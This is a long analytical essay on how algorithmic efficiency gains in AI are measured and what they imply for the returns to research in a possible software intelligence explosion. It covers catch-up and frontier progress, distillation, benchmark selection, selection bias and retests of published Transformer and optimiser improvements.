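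Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) bases its range of 1 to 4 on more than one measure of output. It combines the five estimates above with allowances for later training and new capabilities, and a calculation for algorithms of all kinds. In that calculation, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Employment in programming and the number of computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, and dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

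Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Almost half the families of algorithms in that study hardly improved over several decades, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter doubled in less than a year. With input growing by 7% a year, r would be close to zero for the first group and above 10 for the last. If AI research depended on one algorithm from each group, the one that had hardly improved would soon account for most of the computation.

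Using one measure across tasks avoids some of these problems. Forethought collects OpenAI's estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell. Efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every four to six months for translation, every four months for the board game Go, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The fastest rate is almost 20 times the slowest. The estimates for translation and games are rougher and cover shorter periods, so they may reflect the quick early gains of a new field. Still, if the image recognition figure gives an r of 0.60, the same research input would give about 12 for Dota, a larger difference than any plausible uncertainty about staff growth could explain.

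The estimate of r also depends on the target score within a single task. On Atari games, the amount of practice a system needed halved every 10 months for one target score and every 18 months for another. With staff growth of 0.86, these rates give r values of 0.97 and 0.54.

### Seven years of work on one target

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the time needed to train a language model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026. This measure has the advantage of a long record on a fixed target. Its rate of 0.94 log points a year gives an r of 1.09 with staff growth of 0.86.

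The paper credits the whole reduction to algorithms, but training time depends on the machine as well:

training time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × maximum speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

The factor of 700 measures software progress only if the number and type of chips stayed the same. The paper does not specify the hardware or separate its contribution. If faster chips or more chips had contributed a factor of three, software would have contributed a factor of 233, and r would be 0.91. With a hardware factor of ten, r would be 0.71. A hardware factor of 1.7 would bring r down to one, so we cannot tell whether r is above or below one without a record of the hardware.

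Keeping chips busier would help a laboratory with fixed hardware, even though it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP. But the possible gain is quite limited. In the paper's example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. Past progress of this kind is therefore weak evidence of how much more will follow.

A more basic problem is that GPT-2, whose output Forethought describes as mostly babble, is no use as a researcher. Training such a model 700 times faster adds nothing to the research workforce unless the same methods also reduce the cost of training much more capable models. Some probably do, since Gundlach and colleagues found roughly constant savings from changes to the Transformer since 2017, though only in small models. But people who work on a single target for years can tune the learning rate, the model's shape and the length of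 training to that target, and they would have to redo much of this tuning for a larger model.

Training large models with and without the changes that produced the record is the only way to measure how much those changes help at that scale. If the gain at the scale of current models were a factor of 70 instead of 700, progress would be 0.61 log points a year. If some of the methods worked better at larger scale, progress could be faster than 0.94 log points a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that a fuller measure would account for scale and for performance on practical tasks.

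The paper's calculation uses an estimate that language models in general become three times as efficient each year. Using the GPT-2 rate instead would lower r from 1 to 0.85, and each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would require a gain in research effort of about 18% rather than 15%. These changes are small compared with the effect of replacing image recognition with Dota, but the agreement between the two language-model rates is reassuring only if hardware contributed little to the factor of 700.

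### The falling price of an answer

Inference efficiency, the measure closest to what feeds back into research, also depends on the task. Tadepalli's main estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which uses GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper infers from the prices of openly available models, after allowing for better hardware, that the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (1.17 log points). This gives an r of 1.36.

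Because this estimate covers only a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency to get his baseline r of 1.07. His range for the pooled rate is 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, so r could be between 0.49 and 2.35 with the same staff growth. Pooling the estimates makes the result less dependent on one benchmark, but it also includes gains that don't necessarily make a model cheaper to run.

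The models in that study had to be openly available for a reason. Any company can run an open model on its own chips and sell access to it, so competition keeps the price fairly close to the cost of running it. A company that sells a model nobody else has can charge more, and it can lower its price when a rival appears without making the model any more efficient. For models of equal performance, the change in price has several parts:

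fall in price per answer = fall in compute per answer + fall in the cost of compute + fall in the seller's margin

All the terms are in log points. Only the fall in compute per answer is an efficiency gain, and even that can include some hardware gains if a study measures compute by chip time instead of FLOP. The price of a fixed amount of text can also change by a different amount from the cost of solving a problem. If a new model costs a tenth as much per word but writes five times as many words to solve the same problem, the cost of a solution falls by only half.

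Forethought thinks software is probably responsible for the great majority of the tenfold annual increase in text per dollar, or 2.31 log points. The GPQA estimate of 1.17 is only about half of 2.31, which suggests a smaller share, but the comparison is rough because the two rates come from different models, years and tests. The assumed share makes a large difference to r. With staff growth of 0.86, r would be 2.1 if software accounted for 80% of the fall in prices and 1.3 if it accounted for half.

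Using GPQA to represent the research tasks that AI can already do also assumes that the cost of answering science questions falls at about the same rate as the cost of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Within a task, Tadepalli treats better work as equivalent to cheaper work, so a model that writes much better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, but a benchmark with a fixed passing score would not measure that improvement.

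### When a narrow measure may be enough

The case for a narrow measure is that AI research may itself be narrow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, only the capability that helps find better algorithms feeds back into research, so automated researchers don't need to be good at law or nursing. If they mainly need to write code and reduce a measurable loss, a coding test or a race to train a model quickly could track the feedback loop better than an index built from many benchmarks.

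The paper reports some evidence that AI has become strong at this kind of work. Models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with human researchers' decisions. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. These results come from a company assessing its own models, and the paper cautions that benchmark questions differ from the problems of training real language models.

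Narrow acceleration need not spread to everything else. According to the paper, the broad capabilities that produce economic output accelerate only if:

(direct effect of past progress) + (effect through narrow capability) + (change in how broad capabilities respond to efficiency) > 1

All the terms are elasticities. The first two describe the research loop, and they must add up to more than one for efficiency growth to accelerate. Suppose they add up to 1.2, but the response of broad capabilities weakens by 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency, perhaps because those capabilities need data that nobody has collected. The total is then 0.9, so growth in broad capabilities slows even as growth in algorithmic efficiency accelerates. An economist using a narrow measure would correctly predict the acceleration of AI research but learn very little about its effect on output.

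The case against a narrow measure is that AI research may need abilities that the usual benchmarks leave out. The same paper cites low success rates on complex debugging problems, and a study that found AI systems weak at choosing promising research questions and at completing the work. The paper also suggests that automated researchers may be good at improving benchmark results but less effective at finding major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. If research requires these abilities, efficiency on coding tests matters less as coding requires fewer resources, as in the two-task example.

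Automation could make the measurement problem worse. The paper expects AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. The easily checked tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. As AI does more research, progress on those tasks could accelerate first, which would raise an r estimated from them even if general efficiency hardly changed.

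Because of this possibility, a high r on a single optimisation task is poor evidence of a general acceleration. But progress on easily checked tasks could spread to other tasks. In the paper's example, an AI system that works only on improving benchmark results might discover a way for models to learn from much less data, which would improve many other abilities. Finding out how often this happens would require data from more than one task.

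A better measure would weight tasks by their role in research. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic took a step towards this by dividing its research on AI models into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has published only totals, so outside researchers can't use the categories to build a test. Even with the full list, estimating general efficiency would still require measuring how much compute models need for each category and how that amount changes over time. Staff time is also an imperfect weight, because a task that takes 5% of researchers' hours today could limit the whole laboratory's pace once the other 95% takes almost no time.

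## Matching old capabilities cheaply and reaching new ones

The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 measures how much more efficiently developers can now repeat something OpenAI could already do in 2019. An automated laboratory would also have to train systems better than any that exist, and progress towards that goal may be faster or slower. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to match a capability a model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise, as methods improve, in the highest capability developers can reach with a given large amount of training compute.

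Catch-up and frontier progress can be shown on one chart, with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, capability on the vertical axis, and a rising line for each year's best methods. Better methods shift the line up and to the left. Catch-up progress is the horizontal distance between two years' lines at a given capability, and frontier progress is the vertical distance at the compute of the largest training runs. Suppose this year's methods reach a score of 2.0 with 10^25 FLOP, and next year's reach 2.0 with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP or 2.3 with 10^25. Catch-up progress is then a factor of about six, and frontier progress is 0.3 points.

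If the lines are straight and parallel, an analyst can calculate frontier progress from catch-up progress, or the reverse. Otherwise, frontier progress is harder to measure, because nobody ran 2012 methods with 2023 compute. Measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The vertical axis needs a score that can compare models released years apart. A single benchmark rarely works, because old models score close to zero on hard tests and new ones get nearly everything right on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams:

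score = S(α × (C − D))

S is the logistic function from the ImageNet equation, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and the slope α determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on the first and from 39% to 59% on the second.

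A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results together. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks make it possible to compare models that had no benchmark in common. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It didn't use release dates or training compute, so comparing capability with compute later isn't circular.

The capability scale is arbitrary. In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses a Bayesian version of the fit and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals roughly 24 to 29 points on the index. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 to 16 points.

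A single capability score cannot describe every skill. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better than their score predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

### From capability scores to saved compute

On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore describe each model by:

C = k × ln(F) + b

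Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If k stays fixed, progress is the rise in b, and a rise of Δb cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units. Among models that set new capability records, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

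Rearranging the equation shows how much this depends on k:

growth of efficiency = (growth of capability / k) − growth of compute

Growth in efficiency and compute is calculated in log points but given here as yearly factors. If the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and capability rises by 0.55 units a year, then efficiency grows by a factor of 5.9 when k is 0.168. The factor is 3.5 with the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20, and 22 with the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12. Efficiency growth is higher when k is lower because compute explains less of the improvement in capability, leaving more to be explained by better methods.

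The paper's own results for the separate families are close to these, at about 4 for LLaMA 2, 5 for LLaMA and 20 for LLaMA 3.1. Together, their 95% intervals span 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

Other ways of fitting the same kind of data give different estimates. Estimating k from all models at once raises it to 0.22 and lowers progress at the capability frontier to 2.7 times a year. This k is probably too high, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. A regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20 times a year, but it also separates the effects of compute and methods poorly because the two improved together.

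The paper also estimates both slices directly from the data, without using a value for k. Among models of similar capability, the compute required fell by a median of about tenfold a year, with estimates ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. Among models with similar training compute, capability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year. With k at 0.168, a rise of 0.4 units equals an 11-fold reduction in compute, so the two slices agree. This is weak evidence for parallel lines, though, because each slice uses small groups of models whose trends vary widely.

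Better methods might raise k instead of b, in which case the gain would depend on the scale of training, as with the Transformer and the LSTM. Suppose an old method has a k of 0.16, a new one has 0.20, and both reach the same capability at 10^21 FLOP. The new method then needs 2.5 times less compute to match the old one's result at 10^23 FLOP, and 6.3 times less to match its result at 10^25. A catch-up rate measured at a modest capability would therefore understate the gain at the frontier. The newest of the paper's three families has the lowest k, the opposite of what we would expect if newer methods raised it, but four models per family are too few to test this.

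### The same equation with time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the same calculation, measuring capability by the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They find a k of about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete by about 37%. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 log points a year, and dividing this by k gives about 2.6. Subtracting the growth of training compute leaves 1.27 log points, or a factor of 3.5 a year.

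This measure is closer to useful work than a language model's loss is, and it includes some of the gains from post-training. The estimated rate is about equal to the threefold gain that the 2024 study of language models found for pretraining alone, though one might expect it to be faster. The 95% interval for the newer estimate runs from 1.9 to 37, so post-training could still have added a great deal. The estimate also shares a weakness with the one based on the Epoch index, because its k comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

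### Sixteen to 60 times a year

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reads catch-up progress straight from the chart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and the analysis is by Aaron Scher of its Technical Governance Team. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The calculation has three steps:

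1. Choose a score, starting at 5 and going up in steps of 5.
2. Find each model that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model.
3. Fit a line to the logarithm of those models' compute against their release dates.

Twelve scores had enough models to fit a line. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute each year. Weighting the slopes by judgement, Scher gets an average of a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60 in the title.

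The higher figure, a weighted average of 57, depends heavily on the line for scores of at least 45, where the compute requirement appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that line, the average drops to about 25. The line begins with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week later with much less estimated compute. Scher's full post acknowledges that nobody invented a tenfold improvement in that week. The median is more robust and stays at 16 when Scher removes Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model that critics considered inefficient.

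Several features of the data push the estimate above the others. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass each of the four lowest scores, although weaker models had probably passed some of them earlier. The lines for those scores therefore start from a model that was larger than necessary. The analysis uses reasoning models' scores at their highest-effort settings but counts only training compute, so a recent model can match an older one partly by using more compute for each answer. Choosing the model with the least training compute at each score also favours models whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated.

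Newer models also have an advantage on newer benchmarks, since few developers in 2023 trained their models to use software tools. After allowing for such problems, Scher estimates algorithmic progress at 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. To make this testable, Scher forecast that matching a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would take 20 times less compute a year later. A critic of the method forecast a similar reduction, about 13-fold, in the comments.

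Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year across all of training relies on judgement, because laboratories disclose too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. Anson Ho, who made the estimate, writes that it might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Basis | Annual fall in compute, as a factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon, with k from two families | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
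| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models, with k from three families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Cheapest models of similar capability | 10 | 2–400 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, all training | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each score | 16–57 | 2–30,000 |

The first two ranges are based on 95% intervals, the fourth is an 80% interval, and the other two show the spread between capability levels. The estimates that follow the cheapest model at a fixed capability are higher than those that follow the most capable models, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could be noise.

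### Why followers may improve faster

There is also reason to expect a real difference, because a developer matching an existing capability can learn from the model that reached it first. One way is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as with DistilBERT. If the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it provides no way to surpass them with another 10^25 FLOP.

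A developer can also train a model on text written by a stronger one, which people often call distillation too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines Qwen 2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA's science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. The smaller models were less broadly capable. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% in mathematics, close to R1's 97.3%, but 49.1% on GPQA, where R1 scored 71.5%.

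Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, reduces the training needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a factor of six.

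Data across many models offer less support for a large effect from distillation. When Ho, Denain and colleagues put distilled models back into their dataset, their estimate of progress at the capability frontier fell from 6× per year to about 5×. This is a poor test, because distilled models are seldom the most capable. But the rates for the most compute-efficient models, where distillation should show up most clearly, hardly changed either. Distillation may matter less than individual examples suggest, or many models in the original dataset may have been distilled without their developers saying so.

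Training a small model for longer than usual is a weaker explanation, because it normally saves inference compute but uses more training compute. A follower that trains this way therefore looks less efficient on a measure of training compute. Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, had about 50 times as much text per parameter as the largest. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using the Chinchilla formula to calculate how little compute a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss.

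Longer training saves compute if the earlier model was too large for its data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It has about 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so it could be trained on far more text with the same compute. From this comparison, Epoch AI infers algorithmic progress of two to five times a year. But the newer model also had a better design and better data, and nobody has separated these effects.

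Followers also know that their target is within reach. After DeepMind announced its protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculatively guesses that o1 used ten times as much. Knowing that something is possible saves developers from using compute on dead ends, but they still need to experiment. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

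### Whose research produced the gain

Using the formula for r assumes that a developer's own research input produced its whole efficiency gain, but a follower's efficiency also depends on the leader's research and compute. Suppose a follower's compute requirement falls sixfold in a year, where a factor of two comes from its own research and a factor of three from training on the leader's output. If its research staff doubled over that year, the formula gives an r of 2.6, but its own research had an r of only 1. The lower figure would apply to a laboratory with no leader to learn from.

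Short periods make the error worse. Distillation may give a one-time saving when developers start imitating a model that its creator had to train without a teacher. A fivefold saving adds a factor of about 1.4 a year when spread over five years, but a factor of 11 a year when spread over eight months. Several of MIRI's lines cover only about eight months. In the most extreme case in Ho, Denain and colleagues' data, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release, which would annualise to an improvement of more than 200 million times.

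Counting research staff across the whole field doesn't solve the problem, because that count grows more slowly and would raise r. The denominator is missing the leader's compute, which grows faster than staff. If that compute grows by 1.41 log points a year and is weighted equally with staff growth of 0.86, the denominator rises to about 1.14 and r falls by about a quarter. The equal weighting is only an illustration, since no one has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader's compute.

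The teacher's compute also affects the numerator. If a teacher takes 100 units of compute to train and a student takes 3, the total for one student is 103, so the first developer to train both saves no compute. If ten students share the teacher, the total is 13 units per student. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) counts the teacher's compute, as do the European Commission's draft guidelines, but the datasets behind the catch-up estimates generally leave it out. A laboratory with fixed hardware and no other developer to copy would have to use its own compute to train the teacher.

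Catch-up measures have the important advantage of following the definition of algorithmic efficiency. A horizontal slice holds performance fixed and uses only models that developers actually trained. Frontier measures need either a value of k or a guess about how old methods would have performed with far more compute. In the main estimate from the Epoch index, k depends on 12 models. Scher also sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models, because existing models will help train future ones by default. This argument is a good one when the goal is to forecast how quickly a capability will spread, provided that leading developers keep giving others access to their models.

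The argument about r is strongest when a laboratory distils its own models. It could train one very capable system and then run thousands of smaller imitations as researchers, which would turn catch-up progress into research labour. But a model that takes less compute to train can still be more expensive to run. In one of Scher's comparisons, a Qwen 3 model outperformed a Qwen 2.5 model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per word.

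## Selection of benchmarks, models and published improvements

An estimate of catch-up or frontier progress depends on which tests and models an analyst compares. An estimate that adds up individual innovations depends on which results researchers chose to publish. None of these choices is random, so any of them can bias the measured rate of progress. But even a large bias may leave r unchanged, because r depends on how fast efficiency grows and not on its level. If measured efficiency is the true efficiency A multiplied by an error e, then, in log points:

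growth of measured efficiency = growth of A + growth of e

A constant proportional error in measured efficiency does not affect its growth rate, just as a change of unit does not. If efficiency doubles every year and staff grow by 0.86 log points a year, r is 0.81 even if an analyst always overestimates efficiency by a factor of two. An error that grows by 10% a year adds 0.095 log points to the measured annual growth rate and 0.11 to r.

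Overstating every gain in the same proportion has a similar effect, because the errors accumulate. Measuring each doubling as a factor of 2.2 raises r from 0.81 to 0.92. An error that occurs only once, such as a one-time saving from distillation, matters most over short periods. Wrongly including one extra doubling adds 0.07 to r if the data cover eleven years, and 0.40 if they cover two.

### Tests that come and go

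Researchers usually adopt a benchmark when models begin to show some of the skill it tests. They drop it when the best models get nearly everything right, or when someone finds too many faulty questions. The benchmarks in use at any time therefore tend to cover skills that models are improving at.

Suppose models make no progress on a skill for three years. For the next two years, the compute they need for it falls by 1.5 log points a year, until the models reach the top of the scale. Over the five years, efficiency grows by an average of 0.6 log points a year, which gives an r of 0.70. If the benchmark existed only for the last two years, an analyst would find an r of 1.74. This error doesn't cancel, because the choice of period also determines the measured growth rate.

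The true bias is probably smaller than in this example. Models can improve at a skill before they answer any of the test's questions correctly, so they may have made real progress in some of the years when scores were flat. Combining many benchmarks into one index, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, also corrects for differences in difficulty, but the index cannot include a skill that nobody has tested.

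Developers also train models to do well on popular tests. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's overview of software progress, thinks this makes progress look slightly faster than it is, since only some of the gains carry over to other work. He has no way to measure the effect. This targeting raises r only if it increases over time, because a constant amount would cancel out.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) allows a direct comparison between tests, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the factor was 11. The midpoints of the two parts are about 1.6 years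 apart, so the rates are roughly 1.24 and 1.48 log points a year, which give r values of 1.44 and 1.72 respectively. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have focused on mathematics.

The choice of test can also make progress look like decline. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on public text collections from different years. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. But the test consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so it probably measured little of the benefit of the Pile's variety.

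Faulty questions usually push r the other way. Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong for 10% of its questions, and models never give the key's wrong answers. A model that can solve half the problems scores 45%, and a later one that can solve 95% scores 85.5%. Regressions often use the log-odds of a score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The true log-odds rise by 2.94, but the measured log-odds rise by only 1.98, about a third less, because the same share of faulty questions lowers the log-odds more when a model is near the top of the scale.

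Correcting the benchmark then raises the later model's score from 85.5% to 95%. If an analyst joins the old scores to the new ones without rescoring the earlier models, the whole rise appears as progress in the latest year. A faulty benchmark can therefore make r too low for several years and then too high. Nobody has measured the combined effect on r of adopting, correcting and dropping benchmarks, but the choice of skills probably makes r too high overall.

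### Better methods in larger runs

When Ho and colleagues fitted a curve to published language models, they assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines what happens if this is false. His simplified version of their equation ignores model size and irreducible loss:

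ln L = constant − n × ln D − q × t − n × ε

L is the loss, D is the amount of training text and t is the year. The term ε measures how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of progress is q/n, but the fitted curve leaves out ε, which nobody observes.

If developers with better methods also train on more text, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the text. It then overestimates n and attributes too little improvement to the passage of time, so the estimate of q/n is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with better methods train on less text.

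Whitfill gives reasons why better methods could go with either larger or smaller datasets. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company whose methods are good enough to beat its rivals with a modest dataset has less reason to pay for a bigger one.

Whitfill tested the argument on simulated models with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection. True progress was 0.45 log points a year, equivalent to an r of 0.52. The regression estimate was 0.165 log points (an r of 0.19) when the correlation between text and better methods was 0.5, and 0.93 log points (an r of 1.08) when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed methods differ between developers.

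Whitfill's best-known figure comes from comparing two estimates of n. Experiments that trained models of different sizes with the same method found about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Because n is the denominator of the rate of progress, he infers that the fit may overstate progress about ninefold. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as a possible reduction of about an order of magnitude in the estimated rate, but don't mention that the bias could also go the other way.

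A ninefold correction would cut r sharply because it applies to the growth rate. Progress would fall from 0.99 to 0.11 log points a year, and r from 1.15 to 0.13. The 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated would shrink to about threefold.

Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument, and his equations suggest that selection cannot explain all of it. In his simplified model, the rate at which loss falls equals n times the combined growth of data and data efficiency. The historical record fixes that rate, so if n is nine times larger, the combined growth must be nine times smaller.

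Whitfill's simulation implies that Ho and colleagues found data efficiency growing by about 0.9 log points a year. If datasets grew by 0.7 log points a year, the combined growth was 1.6. Dividing that by nine leaves about 0.18, about 0.5 less than the growth of the datasets alone. Methods would then have become worse each year, but the retraining experiments show that they improved. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but the implied change in methods would be negative for any dataset growth above about 12% a year. Something else must therefore account for much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04. Ho and colleagues attribute it to the scale of the models in their data.

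Ho, one of the researchers Whitfill criticises, concedes in the Epoch AI overview that the objection is potentially devastating. He still thinks the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, partly because different approaches give similar answers. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the pretraining estimates he compares are based on existing models rather than experiments and could share the same bias.

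Two estimates in the work on the Epoch index suggest a smaller correction. The regression on compute and release date, which gave 20-fold progress a year, is subject to Whitfill's problem. The sixfold estimate largely avoids it because it measures the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. The regression gives an r of 3.5, and the sixfold estimate gives 2.1. The regression therefore appears to overstate r, as Whitfill suspected, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of nine, and both estimates are very uncertain.

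Mertens and colleagues address this by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. After this correction, progress shared across developers was 1.24 log points a year, slightly faster than Ho and colleagues' 0.99. Differences between developers therefore don't seem to have inflated estimated progress ninefold, though the two studies cover different years and use different measures. The correction removes only advantages that stayed constant, so the bias would remain if a developer improved its methods and changed its budget at the same time.

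Estimates that track the model reaching each score with the least compute have a different weakness, because they can show progress when developers have only released more models. After Mertens and colleagues accounted for compute, developer and release period, the major developers' models still differed by a factor of 41 in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If efficiency is lognormally distributed, the best of 100 models will be about four times as efficient as the best of ten. If developers released ten models in one year and 100 two years later, with no improvement in the average method, an analyst who tracked only the best models would find fourfold progress, adding 0.82 to r.

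Some of that gain could be real, because other developers may be able to copy the best model's methods. But some of the spread probably comes from models that specialise in the skills tested. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among models from the ten major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues added models from small developers.

### Published gains and retests

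Researchers are more likely to report a change that worked than one that didn't. Suppose they test many changes that have no true effect, and random variation between training runs gives each measurement a typical error of 10%. If they report only changes that appear to save more than 10%, about one in six changes will qualify, with an average reported gain of about 16%. Multiplying the gains from ten such reports gives a factor of more than four. If the ten reports appeared over five years, they would add 0.34 to r even though there was no real progress.

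Selection inflates small gains much more than large ones. With the same noise and threshold, a change that truly saves 5% would have an average reported gain of 17%, while a true gain of 30% would appear as 31%. Publication bias is therefore little reason to doubt the Transformer's gain over older designs, which was many times larger than any plausible noise, but it does matter for the many small improvements reported since then.

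A 10% error in estimated compute is easy to make. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that loss changes very slowly with compute. At the low exponents some studies find, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in estimated compute, so an error of only 0.5% in loss produces an error of about 10% in compute.

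Retests show how many published gains can be replicated. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer in a model of about 220 million parameters, and most brought no clear benefit. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues tested 19 other changes, nearly all of them newer. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on the same data with the same settings and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unchanged model three times from different random starting points.

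Of the 19 changes, six raised the score, six lowered it and seven made no difference beyond the noise. Only two of the improvements remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. One, a rearrangement of the layers that rescale the model's signals, made training fail in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, lets a model give some earlier words zero weight. Training with Softpick succeeded at 3 billion parameters, but it raised the average score at 1.2 billion parameters by only 0.9 percentage points.

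Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can seriously understate how much a change harms a model. Replacing the function that sets how much attention a model gives to each word raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered the average score by 16 points. A list of improvements based only on loss could include changes that make models less useful.

This retest may understate how many of the changes help, because Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each one. Developers had already spent years finding good settings for the standard design, and a new method may need different ones. The changes were also not a random sample of published improvements, so the survival rate may not apply to the rest.

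Retests of optimisers show that tuning can bias a comparison in either direction. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. Earlier papers had mostly claimed that such methods train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as a carefully tuned AdamW, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only its learning rate made it up to twice as fast, enough to account for an entire claimed gain.

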